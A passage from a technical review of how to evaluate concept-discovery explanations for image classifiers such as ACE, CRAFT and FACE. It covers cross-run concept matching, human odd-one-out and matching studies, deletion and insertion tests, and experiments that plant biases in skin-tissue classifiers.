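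Pixel overlap can compare clusters across segmenters, layers and even networks, provided the images are the same, but it penalises differences in size. A cluster of roof lights may lie entirely inside a cluster of whole roofs and still have a low overlap with it. Computing the contained share, the fraction of $A$'s pixels that also belong to $B$, helps to identify these cases. A high contained share with a low overlap means that a larger concept has absorbed the smaller one.

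A larger K can instead split one concept across several clusters. Boubekki and colleagues clustered a transformer's activations for a portrait of a woman with flowers. With three clusters, k-means separated her hair from the flowers. With ten, it put the upper and lower flowers in different clusters. One-to-one matching would pair the original flower cluster with at most one of these two and count the other as new, although its flowers were already in the original cluster.

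Another way to match concepts between two runs is to compare their cluster centres or CAVs by cosine similarity. This works even when the runs use different discovery images, but both must use the same layer of the same network. CAVs vary with the random images used to train them, so cluster centres are usually simpler to use.

If all the segments have large values in the same activations, every pair of cluster centres will have a high cosine similarity, even if the clusters are unrelated. Suppose two centres are (10, 1) and (10, 3), and the average over all segments is (10, 2). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but after subtracting the average they become (0, −1) and (0, 1), with a similarity of −1. It is therefore better to subtract the overall average before comparing centres, and to set the matching threshold by looking at the similarities between unrelated clusters.

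**Comparing examples and ranks.** For each matched pair, the user can count how many of the segments on display in one run overlap a displayed segment in the other. If 30 of 40 do, the examples agree for 75% of the concept dataset. For the scores, Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders. With $n$ matched concepts, no tied scores and a difference in rank of $d_i$ for concept $i$, it is

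$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. Near the output of a network, many TCAV scores can be exactly 0 or 1, which leaves concepts tied. Tied concepts should then share their average rank, and the ordinary correlation of the ranks should replace this formula.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A user explains a police van classifier with superpixels of one size and gets six concepts, then replaces the superpixels with SAM masks and changes nothing else.

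| Concept in the baseline | Best overlap in the SAM run | Baseline score | SAM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Police logo | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Roof lights | 0.22 | 0.78 | no match |
| Windows | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Asphalt | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Sky | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Five of the six concepts have an overlap above 0.5, so the share matched is 83%. Among those five, the wheels and the logo change places and the others keep their order. The rank differences are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives

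$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

The correlation of 0.9 leaves out the roof lights, which had the third-highest score in the baseline, so on its own it can make the change look smaller than it is. A report therefore has to give the share of concepts matched alongside the correlation. The correlation is also less reliable when few concepts match, because with only three matches a perfect correlation arises by chance one time in six.

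The roof lights cover 2,200 pixels in the baseline. All of those pixels lie inside a 10,000-pixel SAM cluster of whole roofs, which gives an overlap of 0.22 and a contained share of 100%, so SAM has merged the lights into the roof. Raising K, the number of clusters, would not separate them. The user needs smaller masks, because no segment shows the lights alone.

The user should check the repeated baseline runs before attributing the missing roof lights to SAM. If the roof lights appeared in all five runs with new starting centres, the change of segmenter is the likely cause. If they appeared in only three, chance may explain their absence from one SAM run, and the user needs several SAM runs to tell.

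Changing one setting at a time can miss interactions like the one in DCBM, where the choice between SAM and Mask R-CNN mattered much more at a small K. A user can instead find the two settings with the largest effects and test them in every combination. With three segmenters, three values of K and five seeds, this takes 45 runs. If small defects might matter, one of the alternatives should also prepare the segments differently, for example by tiling them, since ACE missed the pinholes in the castings at all of its settings.

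The most useful report of such a test gives results for each concept separately. In the invented case, wheels might appear in 44 of the 45 runs and always rank in the top three, while roof lights appear in 19 and rank anywhere from second to ninth. A reader would then know that the wheels' importance does not depend on the settings, and that any claim about the roof lights needs to state the settings used.

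## Testing whether people recognise the concepts and the model relies on them

A concept that appears in every run can still mean nothing to people or play no part in the classifier's decisions. Researchers test recognition by asking people questions about the segments. They test reliance by hiding, revealing or planting concepts and recording how the classifier's predictions change.

### Spotting the odd segment out

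Ghorbani and colleagues showed about 30 people six images at a time and asked which one showed a different concept from the rest. After four practice questions, each person answered 15 questions on ACE's concepts and 15 on hand-labelled concepts from Broden. Participants found the odd image 99% of the time for ACE (14.9 of 15 questions) and 97% for the hand-labelled concepts (14.6 of 15). Guessing would give 17%. ACE's segments therefore belonged together about as clearly as the hand-labelled examples did.

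In a second questionnaire, 30 participants compared four segments of one concept with four random segments from the same class. They picked the concept as more meaningful 95.6% of the time, then described it in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym (a figure caption gives 55%), and 77% used one of the two most common words. For one set, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". Both descriptions fit the pictures, so the classifier might respond to faces or to any part of a person. The participants did not name any hand-labelled concepts for comparison, so it is hard to judge whether 56% is high.

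The difficulty of the odd-one-out task depends on where the odd image comes from. A wheel is easier to spot among five patches of water than a patch of calm water is among five patches of waves. Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT's concepts this way, using five crops and taking the odd one from a different concept of the same class. The 36 machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time and the 37 laypeople 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. When CRAFT split the concepts into sub-concepts at an earlier layer, accuracy rose to 75% for experts and 67% for laypeople, but only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant.

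### Matching a region to its concept

Grobrügge and colleagues gave 41 people a harder task. Each question showed a test image with one region highlighted, beside five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated by the ten segments or regions that expressed it most strongly. Participants chose the candidate that matched the highlighted region, marked which candidates they could recognise, and described those in one or two words.

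Everyone answered five questions for each method, which makes 205 answers per method. The percentages in the first row correspond to 144, 88 and 64 correct answers.

| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67% | 46% | 50% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable and given a unique description | 61% | 38% | 38% |
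| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The last two rows measure how similar the descriptions are using word vectors, which point in similar directions for related words such as "tyre" and "wheel". If people understand the concepts, their descriptions of one concept should be more alike than their descriptions of different concepts. The difference in similarity is 0.21 for HU-MCD, 0.10 for ACE and 0.03 for MCD.

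The change of task can explain much of ACE's fall from 99% to 43%. Suppose the five candidates for a ship are a funnel, a hull and three kinds of water. A person who recognises water but can't tell the kinds apart will match the funnel and the hull every time and the water a third of the time, averaging 60%. The same person could easily pick a funnel out of five patches of water. The matching task also involves a test image, so the method has to assign a new region to the right cluster as well as form a coherent cluster.

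Duplicates explain only part of ACE's low score. Even with duplicates counted, only 46% of its concepts were recognisable. Excluding concepts that shared a description lowered that share by eight points, compared with 12 points for MCD. The 2019 study could easily have missed that people often don't recognise ACE's concepts, because it only asked them whether a concept made more sense than a random set of segments.

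Grobrügge and colleagues excluded anyone who failed the attention checks or scored below 20%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues had used the same threshold when they introduced the matching task to evaluate ICE. Removing low scorers raises the reported averages, but it should not favour one method much, since everyone saw all three methods. With one choice per question, about 60% of people who guess at random will still meet the threshold, because they will get at least three of 15 questions right.

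Participants could also choose up to three candidates, or none. If an answer counted as correct whenever it included the right concept, someone who always chose three at random would be right 60% of the time. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than how far each score is from the 20% expected from one random guess.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, also obtained low scores for ACE when they compared it with six classifiers that make decisions by matching parts of an image to stored examples. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, found 53% of ACE's patches acceptable, compared with 95% for the best method. The workers judged two patches from the same ACE concept to be similar only 31% of the time, the lowest rate of the seven. All seven methods scored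 low on this test, and the best reached 43%.

The first of these results is partly due to the workers' instructions, which defined a good patch as one that contains identifying parts of the subject and nothing else. A patch of asphalt under a car would fail this test, although ACE is supposed to report asphalt if the network uses it. The low similarity score is a more serious problem, because patches from one concept should look alike whether they show the car or the road.

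### Using the explanation to predict the classifier

People may recognise every concept and still learn nothing useful about the classifier. Fel and colleagues therefore tested whether explanations help people predict its answers. Participants studied images together with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predicted the network's output for new images shown without explanations. The utility score is their average accuracy over three sessions, divided by that of people who studied the same images and predictions without explanations. A score above 1 means that the explanations helped.

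The three tasks used a classifier with a known bias (huskies and wolves), one whose visual strategy is hard for non-experts to see (leaves), and one whose failures are hard to understand (two species of fox).

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps of where they appear | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
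| Best heatmap method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

On huskies and wolves, average accuracy was 62% without explanations, 71% with ACE and 94% with the full version of CRAFT. ACE helped less than Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method. CRAFT did better partly because it shows where each concept appears in an image, which ACE's list of clusters doesn't do. On leaves, CRAFT's lead over the best heatmaps was only 0.02.

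No method beat the baseline on foxes. People who saw ACE's concepts averaged 47% correct, compared with 60% for those who saw no explanation. Guessing between the two possible answers would average 50%. The concepts may have drawn attention to features that looked meaningful but did not distinguish between the network's predictions. This result is a good reason to measure what people can do with an explanation as well as whether they can name its parts.

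### Hiding and revealing concepts

None of the recognition tests shows that the network uses a concept. Concept deletion and insertion address this by removing concepts from images or adding them. In pixel form, the tests work as follows:

1. Take images that played no part in finding the concepts.
2. Divide each image into segments and assign every segment to a concept, for example the one with the most similar example in activation space.
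3. Rank the concepts by importance.
4. For deletion, start with complete images. Hide every segment of the top concept and record the network's accuracy, then hide the second concept as well, and so on.
5. For insertion, start with blank images and reveal the concepts in the same order.
6. Repeat both tests with the concepts in random order.

If the ranking is right, accuracy should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. The random order is a necessary comparison because hiding or revealing any five concepts changes a large part of the picture.

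Ghorbani and colleagues ran both tests for ACE on 1,000 ImageNet validation images from the 100 classes they had explained. The top five concepts were enough to restore about 80% of the network's original accuracy. Removing them caused errors on more than 80% of the images that the network had classified correctly. For comparison, the paper plots the results of adding or removing concepts in random order and in reverse order of importance.

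Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with MCD and ACE on 500 validation images from ten classes. They plotted accuracy against the share of pixels hidden, as Vielhaben and colleagues had proposed for MCD. HU-MCD performed best on both tests, although on insertion it was sometimes only level with MCD. ACE did much worse, and its insertion result was close to random.

The two results for ACE are compatible because the tests measure different things. If the top five concepts cover 70% of an image, restoring 80% of the accuracy is impressive for so few concepts but ordinary for that many pixels. The methods also rank concepts differently. HU-MCD and MCD rank them separately for each image, while ACE uses one list of TCAV scores for the whole class. When a police van's logo faces away from the camera, a ranking for that image can move the wheels to the top, but ACE's list stays the same. This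 limits ACE's ability to explain single predictions, but is weaker evidence against its explanation of the class.

HU-MCD's test also included only concepts that appeared in at least 75% of the images, to keep the averages meaningful. So it would exclude a watermark that appeared in one image out of ten, even if the network relied on it heavily.

### Why hidden regions muddy the result

Covering part of an image can itself distort a network's predictions, as Jain and colleagues showed with black squares. Accuracy can therefore drop because the concept is missing or because the altered image looks unnatural.

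Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of police vans, and hiding the wheels reduces this to 50%. If hiding random regions of the same size reduces it to 70%, only about 20 of the 40 lost percentage points are specific to the wheels. Without this control, large concepts would look more important than small ones simply because hiding them covers more of the image.

The problem is worse for insertion because it starts from a blank image. Its first steps therefore use the least natural pictures, and these steps matter most for judging the ranking. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute ACE's poor insertion result to this starting point. The outline of a hidden region can bias the result in the opposite direction, because if it still reveals the object, deletion will underestimate how much the network depends on that object.

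Filling the hole to match its surroundings makes the image look more normal. Vielhaben and colleagues suggested doing this with classical inpainting, which extends nearby colours into the hole. But as Grobrügge and colleagues point out, a fill can restore some of what the test was supposed to remove. If a program fills a hole in a zebra's flank with more stripes, the classifier's accuracy will hardly change.

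Redundant concepts cause a different error. A network might recognise a police van from either its logo or its roof lights, so hiding one makes no difference but hiding both ruins the prediction. Deleting concepts in order of importance would then attribute the entire drop to whichever of the two is deleted second. Hiding concepts one at a time and in pairs would reveal this, although 25 concepts make 300 pairs to test.

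### Removing concepts from the activations

Methods based on matrix factorisation can test a concept without altering the picture. CRAFT describes a layer's activations as amounts of several concepts, so Fel and colleagues set the amount of one concept to zero, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the network. This avoids adding a grey patch, but the rebuilt activations can still differ from any a real image would produce. The test also covers only the layers after the chosen one.

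They used it to compare two ways of ranking the same concepts, TCAV scores and total Sobol indices. To compute a Sobol index, the program multiplies each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, many times over, and records how the class score $Y$ varies. If $M_i$ is the multiplier for concept $i$ and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the others, the index is

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

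This is the share of the variation that would remain, on average, if every other concept stayed fixed. It includes the concept's interactions with others, so it can detect the logo and roof lights in the example where they are redundant.

If the class score is $3M_1 + M_2$, the Sobol indices of the two concepts are 0.9 and 0.1, while TCAV gives both a score of 1 because each raises the class score in every image. In a test on more than 100,000 images, ranking concepts by Sobol index produced steeper deletion and insertion curves than ranking them by TCAV score. However, the Sobol index doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the class score. The first concept would still receive 0.9 if the score were $-3M_1 + M_2$.

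Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, used tests of this kind to compare four methods. Their own method, FACE, adds a penalty to the factorisation used by CRAFT:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW^{\mathsf{T}} \rVert_F^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(h(A)\, \|\, h(UW^{\mathsf{T}})\big)$$

The first term keeps the rebuilt activations $UW^{\mathsf{T}}$ close to the originals $A$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises differences between the class probabilities that the rest of the network, $h$, computes from each. This penalty is included because a small error in the activations can change the prediction if the classifier is sensitive to changes in that direction.

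To turn a deletion curve into one number, they average the loss of accuracy over all the steps. With $r$ concepts and $\mathrm{Acc}_k$ for the accuracy after removing the top $k$, the score is

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{r+1} \sum_{k=1}^{r} (\mathrm{Acc}_0 - \mathrm{Acc}_k)$$

For example, if accuracy falls from 1 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as four concepts disappear, the score is (0 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 1)/5 = 0.66. If it falls to 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0 instead, the score is 0.40, because the important concepts were ranked too low. The insertion score is the average height of the insertion curve. Higher values are better for both scores.

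The table gives the results for ResNet-34 on ImageNet and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | COCO insertion | COCO deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.502 | 0.577 |
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.883 | 0.632 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.971 | 0.894 |

FACE ranks first in every column. According to the paper's text, ACE scored substantially lower than the factorisation methods on both tests, but it beat one of them, ICE, on the ImageNet deletion test. ACE doesn't factorise activations, so its scores also depend on how the experimenters adapted the test to it.

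The comparison also favours FACE because the tests reward preserving the network's predictions, which FACE's penalty is designed to do. On images that the network had originally classified correctly, FACE kept every prediction correct when all its concepts were present. CRAFT kept only 40% for the COCO class "train". A method that has already lost most of the correct predictions cannot get a high insertion score, however well it ranks its concepts. Reporting the accuracy with all concepts present would distinguish this loss from poor ranking.

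The penalty's own contribution is also unclear. In a sweep on ImageNet, the average divergence between the original and rebuilt predictions was 0.302 for every $\lambda$ from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, although the paper gives 10⁻⁵ as an example of a helpful value. For the class "golf", starting FACE's factorisation from a structured first guess instead of a random one raised the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92. Differences in how the methods start their factorisations could therefore explain part of the ranking.

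FACE can also change the explanation. For rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head first, while FACE ranked the fur on the body first. Bhusal and colleagues did not test their concepts on people, so they have evidence about whether the model relies on the concepts but none about whether people recognise them.

### Pasting segments on a blank image

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the network could recognise a class from its top concepts without the structure of the object. For each class, they made 100 images by placing examples of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. The network assigned more than 80% of these images to the right class for 20 of the 100 classes, including zebra and ocean liner, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. These results are far above chance, which should be 0.1% with 1,000 classes, not the 0.001% given in the paper.

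Inception-V3 could thus often recognise a class from scattered pieces of basketball jersey, zebra hide or snake pattern. The result is more convincing because the pieces were on an unnatural background, which usually hurts predictions. Since the pieces were placed at random, it also shows that the network can recognise some classes without seeing the parts in their normal places.

The test does not show that the network needs these concepts. A network that classifies a picture of loose jerseys as basketball might also recognise the sport from a ball in an empty gym. The test also does not show how the network classifies ordinary photographs, where it may combine the jerseys with the court and the players' poses. Since each segment comes from a picture of the class, almost any large segment might be enough for the network to recognise the class. Repeating the test with similarly sized segments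 from four low-ranked concepts would show whether the ranking matters.

The classes that failed are harder to interpret. The network may need the whole object, ACE may have ranked the wrong concepts first, or the edges of the pasted pieces may have disturbed the prediction.

### Planting a bias and looking for it

The most direct way to test an explanation is to use a network when we already know what it relies on. Sauter and colleagues trained networks to classify tiles of skin tissue, planted biases in the training data, and checked whether ACE revealed them. They changed only the bias between conditions and compared ACE with Guided Grad-CAM, a method that produces detailed heatmaps.

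| Bias | How it entered the data | What ACE showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker on one class | A red square in the upper left corner of every cancer tile | A cluster of red squares that supported "cancer" | Detectable |
| Different slide preparation | Melanoma and other tumours came from two collections with different staining and scanning | One significant concept, unrelated to the shape of the cells | Detectable |
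| Wrong class ratio | Half the usual chance of a cancer tile during training | Four of five significant concepts supported "non-cancerous" | Detectable, possibly misleading |
| Missing tissue type | No slides with reticular dermis, a deep layer of the skin | Five significant concepts for "non-cancerous", one for "cancerous" | Detectable, possibly misleading |
| Position | The label depended only on the centre of the tile | Not run, because ACE's cropped segments lose their position | Not detectable |

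ACE was most useful when accuracy measures did not reveal a bias. The network trained with the red square classified every test tile correctly. With the tissue type missing, the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well the network ranks cancerous tiles above healthy ones, stayed at 1.0, but the number of significant concepts for cancer fell from four to one.

The red square was an easy case. SLIC could cut it out neatly because it had a solid colour and a sharp outline, and k-means had plenty of examples to group because the square appeared in every cancer tile. A faint scanner pattern spread over the whole tile would not form a segment of its own.

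The result for slide preparation is weaker than the verdict implies. Sauter and colleagues confirmed it by checking that all the segments in the concept came from the same collection. But all the melanoma slides came from one collection and all the slides of other tumours came from a second, so a cluster drawn from one class would come from a single collection even if the network ignored the staining. They also concede that the bias could be hard to see in the segments at first.

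The charts for the wrong class ratio and the missing tissue type were so similar that a reader could not tell them apart without further information. In both cases, the network seemed to identify healthy tissue by the features of healthy tissue, whereas a pathologist looks for signs of cancer and calls the tissue healthy if there are none. Only someone who knows how pathologists work would recognise this as a warning sign.

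The experimenters also knew which bias they were looking for. A stricter test would give the ACE results from biased and unbiased networks to pathologists who did not know which was which, and count how many biases they found. Sauter and colleagues describe their study as a first demonstration that does not measure how well ACE works.

ACE was usable only after a change to the networks' training. At first, the networks treated the outlines of the grey-padded segments as a feature of cancer, and the concepts looked random. Training the networks on tiles with random grey rectangles solved this. The positive results therefore apply to networks trained this way, and someone with a finished classifier may not be able to retrain it.

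Sauter and colleagues had expected the concepts to be easier to understand than heatmaps, but found them less intuitive than those from everyday photographs. Recognising a patch of stained tissue requires medical knowledge, unlike recognising stripes or the colour red. This was their impression, not the result of a study with clinicians. In the prostate cancer study by Pinckaers and colleagues, a pathologist could interpret the clusters, so the difficulty probably depends on the reader's training and the size of the patches.

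ACE can also reveal biases that nobody planted. *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification* (Amara, König-Ries and Samuel, 2024) applied it to a network trained on PlantVillage, a collection of about 54,000 leaf photographs, and found concepts related to the background and lighting as well as symptoms of disease. This is closer to ordinary use than a planted red square, but the result can't be checked against a known answer. Changing the background or lighting and recording the predictions would provide one.

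### Choosing a test

Testing ACE on a network built with a planted bias shows what kinds of bias it can reveal, but not whether a different classifier is biased. To test whether a particular classifier relies on the concepts, the user needs to delete them from images or insert them. Testing whether people recognise the concepts requires participants who know the subject. Each test also needs a control that shows what the result would be if the concepts were uninformative.

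| Question | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Do the examples of a concept belong together? | Odd one out | Take the odd image from another concept of the same class |
| Can people tell the concepts apart and recognise new examples? | Matching a highlighted region to a concept | Count guesses and multiple choices in the chance level |
| Does the explanation help people predict the classifier? | Predicting its output on new images | A group that studies the same images without explanations |
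| Does the network need the top concepts? | Deletion | Hide random regions of the same size |
| Are the top concepts enough? | Insertion or stitching | Use low-ranked concepts that cover the same area |
| Do the concepts keep the information that later layers use? | Rebuilding the activations from the concepts | Compare the predictions with those from the original activations |
| Can the method reveal a known kind of bias? | Planting the bias | An unbiased network, and judges who don't know which is which |
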